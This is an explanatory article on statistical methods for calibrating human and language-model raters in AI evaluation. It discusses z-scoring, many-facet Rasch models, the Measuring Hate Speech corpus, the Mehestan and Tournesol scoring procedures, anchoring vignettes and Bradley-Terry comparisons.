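A third rater gave all 100 sentences scores between 83 and 87. This rater's standard deviation was 0.78, so a one-point difference becomes 1.3 standard deviations, the same as a 32-point difference from a rater whose standard deviation is 25. On some screens, one point is about six pixels of mouse movement. Z-scoring therefore gives this rater's accidental mouse movements as much weight as other raters' judgements.

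Raters must also broadly agree on the order of the items for a common scale to measure much. Across pairs of English–Japanese raters, the rank correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25.

### When separate rescaling is defensible

Separate rescaling is best suited to comparisons in which the overall level of the scores does not matter. For example, in the 2022 evaluation of *ELQA*, a collection of questions and answers about English, raters scored five answers to each question, three from AI systems and two from people on a website, on a scale from 1 to 5. To compare the five sources, each rater judged all five for every question. A generous rater raises the scores of all the sources together, so converting each rater's scores to z-scores removes the generosity without favouring any source. Developers can do the same when comparing several versions of a model.

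If raters score different items, developers need at least to assign the items at random from a common pool and give each rater enough of them for a reliable mean. If they can't assign items at random, they need some shared items to link the raters. When raters seem to differ only in severity, centring (subtracting each rater's mean) is safer than also dividing by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise from raters whose scores barely vary. Ranks are suitable when a developer trusts the order of a rater's scores but not the distances between them.

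Separate rescaling is hard to justify for a harm cut-off. The cut-off is meant to identify items that are too harmful to allow, but a rescaled score only shows how harmful a rater found an item compared with the others they rated. Even in a set of entirely harmless requests, some would have z-scores above 1. Separate rescaling is also hard to justify in a study of whether groups differ in how much harm they see, because it assumes that differences in raters' average scores don't reflect real differences in their judgements.

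When raters are entitled to make a decision, giving them equal say is a recognisable ideal of fairness, and a developer could adopt z-scores and announce the rule in advance. But participants would then need to know that they cannot say that everything on the list is unacceptable. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, since a rater can give one objection the greatest possible weight by scoring every other item at exactly 0.

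## Estimating rater severity with the many-facet Rasch model

Unlike rescaling each rater's scores separately, the many-facet Rasch model can distinguish a lenient rater from one who received harmless items, as long as raters share some items. It calculates the probability of each answer from one number for the item, one for the question and one for the rater. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests, and John Michael Linacre added raters in the late 1980s.

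### The model with two answers

Suppose raters answer yes or no to whether a comment is hateful. The model is

log(P(yes) ÷ P(no)) = item score − question difficulty − rater severity

The left side is the log-odds of a yes, in units called logits. At 0 logits, a yes is as likely as a no. The item score represents how hateful the comment is. A question is more difficult if a comment has to be more hateful to get a yes, so "Does it call for killing?" is more difficult than "Is it negative?". High severity here means a rater says yes less often.

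Suppose a comment has an item score of 1 and the question has a difficulty of 0. For a rater of severity 1, the log-odds of a yes are 0, so the rater says yes half the time. For a rater of severity −1, the log-odds are 2, so the rater says yes about 88% of the time. If the comment's score were 5, the two raters would say yes 98% and 99.8% of the time. Their answers would be almost the same even though their severities still differ by 2 logits, and centring does not account for this narrowing at the ends of a scale.

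Severity can be estimated without knowing how hateful the comments are. Consider only the comments on which these two raters disagree. The odds that the more lenient rater is the one who said yes are

e^(difference in severity) = e² = 7.4 to 1

The item score and the question difficulty cancel out, so the figure is the same for mild comments and vicious ones. In practice, software searches for the scores, difficulties and severities that together make the recorded answers most probable.

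The cancellation only works if the two raters have judged some of the same comments or are connected by a chain of other raters with comments in common. If two teams share no comments and no raters, an analyst can add 1 to every item score and every severity in one team without changing any prediction, so the data cannot determine one team's position relative to the other. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters per item, but warn that this is not enough if a group of raters scores only items that no one else scores.

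### Category thresholds and fit

For a scale with more than two answers, the model compares each category k with the one below it:

log(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = item score − question difficulty − rater severity − τₖ

The category threshold τₖ is the point at which category k becomes more likely than category k − 1. Some versions of the model use the same thresholds for all raters. Others estimate separate thresholds for each rater, so they capture centrality and extremity as well as severity. The table gives the model's predictions for three raters on a three-point scale, where x is the item score minus difficulty and severity.

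| Category thresholds | Middle answer at x = 0 | Middle answer at x = 2 | Highest answer at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 58% | 27% | 72% |
| −3 and 3 | 91% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 and −1 | 16% | 5% | 94% |

Widely spaced category thresholds therefore indicate centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish state both this relationship and its reverse in the same paragraph, but they correctly label larger values of their measure, the standard deviation of a rater's category thresholds, as more centrality. In the last row the category thresholds are disordered, with the second lower than the first, so the middle answer is never the most likely one, whatever the item.

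Two fit statistics compare the answers with the model's predictions. For each answer, the analyst squares the difference between the recorded and the expected score and divides it by the variance the model predicts. Outfit is the plain average of these ratios, so a few surprising answers can dominate it. For example, a rater who says no when the model predicts a yes with 88% probability adds a ratio of 7.4. Infit gives more weight to answers that were hard to predict. Both should be near 1. Values well below 1 mean that the answers are more regular than the model predicts, for example because the rater keeps choosing the same option.

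If every rater answered at random, the model would give all items nearly the same score, and the fit statistic would still be close to 1, the value that indicates good fit. Analysts therefore also report reliability, which would be close to 0 in this case. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimated scores that is not estimation error.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The released corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. The team asked raters ten questions, on topics such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, instead of a single yes-or-no question about hate speech.

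The team planned the overlap before collecting any ratings. Each rater received 26 comments, of which 20 were new and 6 came from a small reference set that ranged from support to calls for genocide. Four raters judged each new comment, and between 500 and 1,200 judged each reference comment. This connected all raters and comments in one network, with an average of 3.6 steps between two points. Because the comments were spread across the range, no rater saw only mild or only vicious material.

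The estimated difficulties ran from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, broadly in the order the team had expected. One reference comment, which demanded that the members of an ethnic group be deported or killed, scored 2.69. The violence question had a difficulty of 2.22, so the model predicts that a rater of severity 0 would find a call for violence in this comment 62% of the time. For raters of severity 1 and −1, the figures are 37% and 81%. The model adjusts for these differences when estimating a comment's score, so a yes from a rater who seldom says yes raises the score more than a yes from one who often does.

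Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters must apply the questions consistently but need not agree with one another. They report a reliability of 0.94 for both comments and raters. The figure for comments is probably too high, because the standard model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as ten independent pieces of evidence. The team expects a model that groups these answers to give a more accurate figure.

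The team had to edit the ratings considerably before they fitted the Rasch model. Raters could not reliably distinguish the answer options, so the team merged some of them and reduced the questions on status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two answers each. It also removed 31.6% of the raters. Many of these raters had rarely marked a comment as being about an identity group, although at least 6 of their 26 comments were. Raters who marked no group skipped most of the remaining questions, which gave them an incentive to choose that answer.

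Other grounds for removal are harder to defend. The team excluded raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and those with extreme estimated severity. The model is supposed to correct for severity, and removing raters for it changes whose judgement the scale represents. The 2020 paper does not report how many raters the team removed for this reason.

The correction can also carry over to an automatic classifier. Kennedy and colleagues trained language models to predict each rater's ten answers from the comment's text and the rater's severity, then converted the predicted answers into a score. The best model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the Rasch scores, compared with 0.66 for Google's widely used toxicity classifier, which was trained for a different target. A simpler model that predicted the score directly did about as well as the best model.

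### A changed ranking without a common scale

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to data from OpenAI's early work on using human feedback to train models to summarise. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Here, high severity means giving low scores for quality.

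Agreement between raters was weak. Across 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa, a variant of Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because most raters gave very many 7s, which lowers kappa even when raters often agree. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

The model T5 ranked first by raw average score, followed by a model trained on news summaries and one trained with human feedback. After the Rasch correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the models compare, and that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

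The new order is weak evidence for this, because they fitted a separate Rasch model to each of the 19 sources and describe no step that puts the results on one scale. Each fit has its own zero. Suppose two raters with severities of 1 and 2 score one source. If its fit sets their average severity to 0, the severities become −0.5 and 0.5, and the summaries' scores all drop by 1.5 logits. Scores for another source with more lenient raters would drop by less. Comparing the two sources' average scores would then reflect the choice of zero as well as the quality of the summaries.

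Correcting for severity could also do little to change the order of the sources, because most raters scored all 19 versions of each article they worked on. A harsh rater therefore lowered every source's average by a similar amount. When Riley and colleagues assigned translations this way, rescaling the scores often brought only a modest gain. The large change in order may therefore come from the separate scales, the estimates of centrality, or the conversion of scores near the top of the scale into logits. A simpler Rasch model without rater terms had already moved one model trained with human feedback from third place to second.

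Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint version with a term for each source, but could not estimate it. This is expected when every summary also has its own score, because raising a source's term and lowering all its summaries' scores by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. They could probably have avoided the problem by fitting one model to all the summaries without source terms, then averaging the summaries' scores for each source.

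The results are more useful for checking raters. Rater 10 was severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale for many sources, which is a good reason to talk to that person. The paper also suggests flagging the 5% of raters with the most extreme values, but a percentage rule would flag someone even in an excellent team.

### Harm scores from veterinary experts

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, fitted the model once to all their harm ratings. They split AI-written answers to veterinary questions into 4,068 claims. Three experts rated from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A drug dose would get a 5 and the name of a statistical test a 1. The experts' agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

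Their model estimates category thresholds for each rater. A rater with lower thresholds gives high harm scores more readily. To combine the ratings, the team averaged the thresholds across raters to define an imaginary typical rater, then calculated the score this rater would be expected to give each claim. The corrected scores are therefore on the original scale of 1 to 5, which is easier to use than logits.

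It also changes what a cut-off means. When a claim's expected score is 3.43, the typical rater has an even chance of giving it 4 or more. Kartáč and colleagues therefore counted a claim as high-risk from 3.43 upwards in the human data, and from 4 upwards when a language model had given a single whole-number score. A cut-off of 4 in the human data would have missed claims that the typical rater was more likely than not to score 4 or higher.

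Infit and outfit were close to 1 for every rater, and reliability was 0.76 for claims and 0.99 for raters. The team concludes that the experts score consistently but differ in how they use the scale. The figures support the claim of consistency, but they do not show that the experts differ only in how they use the scale. A vet who has seen more dosing accidents might consistently give higher scores because they view the danger differently.

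### Nine language models on the human scale

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the Rasch model can compare their severity with that of people if both are measured on a common scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the model separately to human and AI raters of summaries, so a severity of 1 in one group may not equal a severity of 1 in the other. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, avoided this problem by fixing the comment scores and question difficulties at their values from the human hate speech ratings. They estimated only the severities and category thresholds of nine language models, using 70 reference comments.

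All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater, which here means they judged content hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was below −1. For a model at −1, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are 2.7 times those for a human rater at 0. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less content as hateful (severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index).

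A single severity value for each rater misses differences between questions. The language models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicts, but were more reluctant to answer yes about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models saw a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models saw a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally. If a developer replaced human raters with language models, the effect on which comments were flagged would therefore depend on the question used, and subtracting one severity value would not correct for this.

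When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the models' answers separately, the category thresholds from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" were disordered for the same three grave questions. Yet the models agreed well with one another about violence (an alpha of 0.758). High agreement therefore does not show that each step up a scale means more of the quality being measured. A cut-off between "agree" and "strongly agree" would be hard to justify for these questions.

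The prompt also affected severity. Asking the ten questions in reverse order, with genocide first, made most models flag less. The change was significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of moving to a more hateful answer dropped by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. When MiniMax M2.5 answered one question at a time, its severity changed from −0.40 to −1.03. A severity estimate therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

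Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether each model's severity depended on which group a comment targeted. Across nine models and 14 groups, 82 of 126 adjustments were statistically significant, though with up to 5,990 comments even small differences can be significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most were slower to flag comments about gay people. "Expected" here means in line with the human raters' scores, so a gap means that models and people differ about a group, but either could be wrong.

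### Severity that changes with time or content

The standard model gives each rater one severity for the whole project. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring. The rater who found 5.6% of passages annoying on one day and 10.0% on another would have drifted by 0.63 logits if the two batches were equally annoying. An analyst can estimate a separate severity for each day or week, but needs shared items in every period to distinguish a change in the rater from a change in the material.

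*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets severity vary with the question and the individual case. Each rater's adjustments for individual cases average 0, and the model estimates their spread. A small spread means that the rater judges different cases with similar severity. These adjustments are hard to separate from noise when raters answer only one question about each case.

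They also model the influence of the previous case. The rater's average adjustment for the current case becomes

ρ × score of the previous case

where ρ is a separate number for each rater. A positive ρ gives a contrast effect, so that the next comment seems milder, and a negative ρ gives an assimilation effect. With ρ = 0.3 and a previous score of 2, severity rises by 0.6 and the odds of a yes fall by 45%. A separate curve tracks how sharply raters distinguish between cases as they work, which could reveal a warm-up period or fatigue. Mignemi and colleagues apply the model to smell perception and to the assessment of health-care professionals, so its value for harm ratings is still untested.

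The most important extension for value data lets severity depend on both the rater's group and the group a comment targets. Suppose raters from group G are 1 logit more inclined to see hate in comments about G but rate other comments like everyone else. If half of the comments they rate are about G, the standard model gives them a severity of about −0.5. It then adjusts their ratings of other comments as if they were too ready to find hate, and the single severity estimate doesn't show that the difference is limited to comments about G.

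With an interaction term, the model can give raters from G a severity of 0 and a separate adjustment of −1 for comments about G. The analyst can then subtract each person's general severity and keep the group adjustment. At a difficulty of 0, a comment about G might have a score of 0.5 for other raters (a 62% chance of a yes) and 1.5 for raters from G (an 82% chance). A developer can see both figures before deciding which one a cut-off should use.

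Sachdeva and colleagues calculated a related measure, the lean, from each rater's severities for two targeted groups. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a separate Rasch model for each of eight targeted groups. Each model shows how readily a participant flags hate against that group compared with other participants. The eight models have separate zeros, so they do not by themselves show whether a participant flags hate against one group more readily than against another.

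Even an interaction term assumes that the difference is the same for every comment about a group. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki found a small difference between white raters and raters of colour that varied with the meaning of the comment. These terms also cannot solve the identification problem. If members of G see more hate in every comment, the model includes the difference in their severities and removes it from the comment scores, whether it comes from habit or conviction.

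### Can one scale represent a disagreement about values?

The model gives each item a single score. This assumes that a more hateful comment always has a higher chance of receiving an answer indicating more hate, which Kennedy and colleagues list among their requirements. Raters may differ in how severely they judge comments, but they must agree on which of two comments is worse.

People who disagree about values often violate this assumption. Suppose half of the raters find a joke about religion hateful and a joke about gay people harmless, and the other half think the reverse. All of them call jokes hateful equally often, so they have the same severity. Both jokes get the same middling score as a joke that everyone finds borderline, although no rater finds either of them borderline.

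The problem is worse for a minority, because the majority's answers largely determine the scores. A rater who keeps saying no where the model predicts an 88% chance of a yes has an infit of 7.4, far above the 1.9 at which Kennedy and colleagues removed raters. A high infit doesn't show whether a rater is careless or consistently applies different principles. In the Rasch tradition the data must fit the model, and Sachdeva and Boudol describe poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept. Requiring fit is reasonable when designing a questionnaire, but it silences dissent if researchers delete the raters who don't fit.

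*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presents the model as a tool for perspectivism, the view that datasets should preserve differences between raters' perspectives. The published corpus keeps each rater's answers, so others can study these differences. But adjusting a comment's score for rater severity removes part of the raters' perspectives from that score.

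Defenders of the Rasch model can reply that a score need not be a true answer. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* assumes no correct labels and treats a participant's Rasch score only as a tendency to label comments as hate. But the model still assumes the same order of items for every participant.

The assumption is more plausible for some questions than for others. People with opposed politics can often agree on which of two comments comes closer to calling for violence, even if they disagree about whether a platform should remove either. Using several descriptive questions also leaves the decision about what to block for a later step. Still, the ten hate speech questions did not all measure the same thing equally well, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.31 to 0.93.

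Analysts can also test the assumption by checking, after fitting the model, whether raters from the same group depart from its predictions on the same items and in the same direction. This pattern would suggest a shared conviction rather than carelessness. If it is strong, analysts can estimate separate item scores for each group, linked through questions and items that the groups treat alike, or use a model with several scores per item. Both approaches need more ratings, and a developer who wants a single decision must still choose how to combine the scores.

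## Linking raters through items they have both scored

An analyst can also put raters on one scale without modelling every answer, by comparing the scores that two people gave to the same items. Suppose rater 1 scores the harm of items a, b and c at 0, 10 and 20, and rater 2 scores a, b and d at 50, 55 and 70. Rater 1 put 10 points between a and b, and rater 2 put 5, so the analyst doubles rater 2's scores. Rater 2's score for item a becomes 100, but rater 1 gave it 0, so the analyst also subtracts 100. On rater 1's scale, d then scores 2 × 70 − 100 = 40, twice as far above a as c is. A system that blocks everything above 30 would block d and allow c. Min-max scaling each rater's scores separately would have given c and d the same score of 1, because each is the most harmful item its rater saw.

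This result depends heavily on one gap of 5 points. If rater 2 had given b a 52, the factor would be 5 and d would score 100. If rater 2 had given b a 60, the factor would be 1 and d would tie with c at 20. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, professional translators' scores differed from their own earlier scores by about 10 points, so two shared items are far too few for a 100-point scale.

Linking also leaves the identification problem unsolved: if rater 2 sincerely thinks that a is quite harmful, the shift of −100 deletes that belief.

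### How Mehestan finds a common scale

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to large groups with an algorithm called Mehestan. It is meant for platforms where each person scores only a small fraction of the items and some people score dishonestly.

They first prove that rescaling each rater's scores separately cannot work in this setting, even if all raters are honest and agree. In their proof, the true scores of the items are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each rater scores items 1 and 2 plus one other. Min-max scaling gives the other item a 1 whether its true score is 3 or 300. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the combined scores and the true ones falls to zero. The proof also covers z-scores.

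Mehestan starts with min-max scaling anyway, so that each rater's scores run from 0 to 1. It then looks for a factor for each rater. Every rater m who shares at least two items with rater n casts an implicit vote on n's factor:

vote = average of (gap between two items in m's scores ÷ gap between them in n's scores)

The average covers all pairs of items that both raters scored, as long as each rater gave the two items different scores. Rater n's factor is roughly the mean of these votes, including a vote of 1 from n. The third step finds a shift in the same way, from the average difference between two raters' rescaled scores on their shared items. The last step combines everyone's adjusted scores for each item.

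With plain means, the opening example works out as follows.

| | Rater 1: a, b, c | Rater 2: a, b, d |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scores | 0, 10, 20 | 50, 55, 70 |
| After min-max scaling | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Votes on the factor | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Factor | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| After the factor | 0, 0.375, 0.75 | 0, 0.375, 1.5 |
| Shift | 0 | 0 |

The raters now agree about b, and d is again twice as far above a as c is. The common scale lies between the two raters' scales, so neither served as the standard.

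The formula ignores the direction of the gaps. If rater 2 had scored a at 55 and b at 50, the two raters would disagree about which item is worse, but rater 1's vote would still be a positive factor based on the sizes of the gaps. The algorithm therefore treats disagreement about order as information about scale. It also has no good way to handle a rater who finds every item equally intolerable. Min-max scaling is undefined for this rater, so Mehestan sets all their scores to 0, and the shift then moves those scores to about the average that other people gave the same items.

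### What the method guarantees

Mehestan replaces the plain means with versions that limit each person's influence. When it averages the votes on a factor or a shift, it clips votes that are too far from a central value. The permitted distance grows with the number of votes, so in a large enough group nothing is clipped and the result is the ordinary mean. To combine the adjusted scores x₁, x₂, … for an item, it chooses the number z that minimises

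z² ÷ (2ℓ) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + …

Without the first term, z would be the median. The first term pulls z towards 0, and this pull grows as z moves away from 0, while each rater pulls with the same limited force. ℓ determines how far one rater can move the result.

Allouah and colleagues prove two properties of the whole procedure. The first is that removing all of one rater's scores changes the result for any item by less than a limit, L, even after counting the effect on other people's factors and shifts. A group of F dishonest raters can therefore change a result by at most F × L. An ordinary mean has no such limit if scores are unbounded. A median can jump too, because if half the raters give an item 0 and half give it 1, one extra rater decides whether the median is 0 or 1.

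The other property applies when raters all hold the same view and differ only in their factors and shifts. If enough of them score each item, Mehestan recovers the shared view exactly, apart from one factor and one shift common to all items. The proof requires every two raters to have at least two items in common, and each rater must have given those items different scores. This is much stricter than the requirement in a Rasch design, where a chain of overlaps can connect raters who have no items in common.

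The proof also asks for many raters. The sufficient number per item is

(8 ÷ L) × (largest gap between items ÷ smallest gap)²

where the smallest gap excludes ties. With L = 0.1 and a largest gap ten times the smallest, this is 8,000 raters for each item. Halving L, for better protection against dishonest raters, doubles the number. Smaller groups may still get useful results, but without the guarantee of exact recovery. In the opening example, setting L to 0.1 would raise rater 2's factor from 1 to only 1.004, which is practically no correction.

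In harm ratings, the pull towards 0 makes an item that few people have scored look harmless, even if all of them found it extremely harmful, because 0 is usually near the harmless end. The final step uses ℓ = L/7, so if L is 0.1 and every rater's adjusted score for an item is 1, seven raters produce a combined score of 0.1, and it takes 35 to reach 0.5. On a platform that recommends good videos, the same pull is a sensible precaution, because a video with few supporters stays near 0. A developer who wants that caution in a safety filter could have people score safety instead of harm, so that items with few scores start at the unsafe end.

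### Manipulating the normalisation step

Rescaling each rater's scores separately is crude, but it prevents one rater from changing how another rater's scores count. Linking raters removes this protection. Allouah and colleagues warn that a dishonest rater could try to shrink someone else's scale until the system treats that person as nearly indifferent between two items they see as very different.

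Under the vote formula, an attacker can shrink an opponent's scale by giving almost the same score to the two items being compared and an extreme score to some third item, which produces a vote near 0. To enlarge an ally's scale, the attacker gives 0 and 1 to two items that the ally scored 0.50 and 0.51, which produces a vote of 100. With a plain mean, the second attack is much stronger. If nine honest votes equal 1, one hostile vote of 0 lowers the opponent's factor to 0.9, but one friendly vote of 100 raises the ally's factor to 10.9. Shrinking somebody's scale to a tenth takes nine hostile votes for every honest one, which is feasible only for someone with many fake accounts.

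Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 honest raters and 300 items. All raters held the same underlying view, but each scaled and shifted their scores by random amounts. To imitate uneven coverage, half of the raters never scored the best 20% of items and the other half never scored the worst 20%. The researchers then compared each method's results with the true scores.

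Mehestan recovered the true scores when raters scored many items, but even then a plain median and a median of min-max scores did not. When raters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than the median of min-max scores because too few raters had items in common. Its advantage over that median was larger when a few items had extreme true scores, because min-max scaling then squeezes all the other scores together.

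In the test with dishonest raters, each honest rater scored about 8% of the items, so any two of them had only about two items in common on average. The dishonest raters scored every item and all gave the same random scores. Mehestan with L = 0.1 resisted them better than a version with no limit on influence, whose normalisation step was vulnerable. The limit reduced accuracy only slightly when all raters were honest.

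These conditions favour the method, because the simulated raters all held the same convictions and never wavered, and the attackers did not craft their scores to distort a particular person's scale. Allouah and colleagues leave the question of whether people can gain by scoring strategically to later work. They also conjecture that no method with a limit like L can always recover a view that only a majority shares. If so, the proof for unanimous raters does not extend to contested cases.

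A limit per account also gives little protection if one person can open thousands of accounts. With L = 0.1, ten accounts could move an item's score by up to 1, the full range of a rater's scores after min-max scaling. Any open platform that uses such a method needs a way to decide which accounts to trust.

### Who sets the scale on Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to help decide which ones should be recommended more widely. Its scoring procedure, Solidago, estimates each contributor's scores from these comparisons, then links the scores across contributors with an adapted version of Mehestan. *Tournesol* (2022) describes the procedure, which has changed since; the details here are from the September 2024 revision.

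The main change is that only some contributors set the common scale. Solidago selects the 100 most active among those with enough trust, and fits the other contributors' scores to theirs. Very active contributors are more likely to have scored the same videos as everyone else, and an attacker needs more than a batch of new accounts to influence the scale. Using a small group also saves computation. The original algorithm may have to compare every pair of items for every pair of raters, so doubling the numbers of both items and raters could multiply the work by sixteen.

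The choice of these 100 people matters when contributors disagree about which differences are important, but would hardly matter if their scores differed only by a factor and a shift. Suppose the active users rate the harm of two posts about a religious minority at 40 and 42, and a member of that minority rates them at 10 and 90. If these are the only shared items, the member's factor is 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025, and the adjusted scores become 40 and 42. The procedure has replaced the member's strong conviction that the second post is more harmful with the active users' near-indifference, although nobody acted dishonestly.

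Overlap on more topics would help. If everyone also rated two political posts at 20 and 80, averaging over all six pairs of items would give the member a factor of about 1.3, and the disagreement about the religious posts would remain visible. A developer should choose shared items from many topics, including some on which the groups have little reason to disagree. Choosing the calibrating raters from several groups, instead of by activity alone, would address the same problem.

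Selecting a reference group also weakens the mathematical guarantee. Allouah and colleagues point out that methods based on reference items or reference users usually fail their test of limited influence, since the results can jump when the reference set changes. On Tournesol, a new contributor who displaces the hundredth most active user could in principle cause this. The original title of *Tournesol* mentioned "security guarantees", but the 2024 revision has no end-to-end guarantee for the procedure.

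Solidago also corrects for the fact that contributors choose which videos to judge. People tend to pick videos they think are worth watching, so the middle of their scores does not represent a mediocre video. Solidago therefore sets the zero point low, with about 15% of scores below it, and then standardises the spread. Both steps affect which videos Tournesol recommends, because a video must score at least 20 to be recommended. The 15% figure is a convention about how people select videos, and the shared scores alone are not enough to verify it. Changing it would change which videos reach the cut-off, even if contributors' judgments stayed the same. In a project where volunteers mostly report harmful material, the selection bias would be reversed, and the same correction would make it worse.

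The project also suspects that its contributors are a biased sample, which no choice of factor or shift can fix. Tournesol's *Solidago* (2023), the software package's page, lists the platform as a user of the code and provides synthetic experiments on resilience and bias in what people choose to engage with. Hoang signs *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, a column on events of February 2026, as Tournesol's co-founder and executive director. Hoang also helped design Mehestan, and the evidence for the scaling method is still mainly from simulations, so an independent test on real contributors would be particularly valuable.

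### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a simpler way to use shared items, which relies only on how each respondent's ratings order them. Gary King and colleagues proposed it in 2004 for questions that people in different countries answer on different personal scales. Respondents rate their own situation and several short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes. The researcher then records where each respondent's self-rating falls among their vignette ratings.

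With two vignettes, a milder one and a graver one, the recoding rule is:

| The person's answer is | New score |
|---|---|
| below the milder vignette | 1 |
| equal to the milder vignette | 2 |
| between the two | 3 |
| equal to the graver vignette | 4 |
| above the graver vignette | 5 |

Each further vignette adds two categories. If someone gives both vignettes the same score or reverses their order, some answers fit more than one category, and the researcher can record only a range of categories.

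King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents. Correcting the ratings with vignettes reversed the order, because many Chinese respondents had rated fictional people with very little influence higher than themselves.

The rule is easy to apply to harm ratings. In the first example of raters A, B and C, answers X and Y can serve as the vignettes. A and B both scored W below X and Z above Y, so their scores for W become 1 and their scores for Z become 5. C scored W the same as X and Z the same as Y, so C's recoded scores are 2 and 4. The method needs no factor or shift, and uneven steps on a rater's scale do not distort it. However, it discards distances, so an item slightly worse than Y and one vastly worse both become 5.

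The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the case of interest. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette to describe the same level of the quality in question, apart from random error. Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. In 2011 Arthur van Soest and colleagues compared Irish students' judgements of their own drinking with the amounts they reported drinking, and found that correcting the judgements with vignettes brought the two closer together. That year Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested reports of cognitive and physical functioning by older people in England. They rejected both assumptions, although with a less demanding test they did not reject response consistency for cognition.

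For AI ratings, response consistency is probably easier to defend than vignette equivalence. A rater judges a vignette and a chatbot's answer as the same kind of thing, whereas a survey respondent has to compare their own health with a stranger's. Vignette equivalence fails if members of a targeted group see more harm in a vignette than other raters do, and the recoding then removes that difference in conviction as if it were only a difference in how they use the scale. A joke about a minority will not mean the same thing to everybody, though a clear threat to a named person may come close.

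AI researchers already use related designs. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, includes reference comments, but it uses a Rasch model instead of recoding answers by their position among the vignettes. A developer with a fixed cut-off could use the simpler recoding rule directly, by choosing a vignette at the boundary of what the system should allow and asking raters whether each new item is worse. The developer would still have to justify the choice of vignette and check that raters from different groups understand it the same way.

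## What pairwise comparisons correct and what they leave

Pairwise comparisons remove a rater's constant severity without a rating scale, vignettes, shared items or a statistical correction. But the problem of comparing scales returns, less visibly, when a developer pools the choices of different people.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a utility u for the rater, with higher numbers for better answers:

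P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × [u(a) − u(b)]))

β measures how consistently the rater chooses. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at a very high β the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher utility. With β = 1, the rater picks the better answer 88% of the time if the gap is 2, and 99.8% of the time if it is 6.

If a generous rater adds a constant c to the utility of every answer, the gap between answers a and b becomes [u(a) + c] − [u(b) + c], which is still u(a) − u(b). Raters A and B in the first section, whose harm scores always differed by 40 points, would therefore make the same choices. Centrality and extremity also matter less, because a choice records only which answer is better.

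Like centring, pairwise comparison removes raters' convictions about how good or bad an answer is in itself, because a rater who finds both answers intolerable still has to pick one. A Bradley-Terry reward model uses only the difference between two answers' utilities, so it has no natural zero, and a developer cannot find a cut-off for harm from comparisons alone.

### Strength of preference and consistency

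The formula uses only the product of β and the gap. A rater with a gap of 4 and a β of 0.5 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a gap of 0.5 and a β of 4. The first has a strong preference but chooses with a lot of noise, while the second has a weak preference and chooses with little noise. We can't tell them apart from their choices, however many times they repeat the comparison. Standard training in effect sets β to 1 for everybody, so it would assign both raters a gap of 2.

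Pooling causes trouble even if β is 1 for everyone. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y by 2 units, and 40% prefer Y by 6.

| | Gap in favour of X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 2 | 88.1% |
| 40% of people | −6 | 0.2% |
| Average | −1.2 | 52.9% |

X wins about 53% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores X 0.12 higher than Y, even though Y's mean utility is 1.2 higher than X's.

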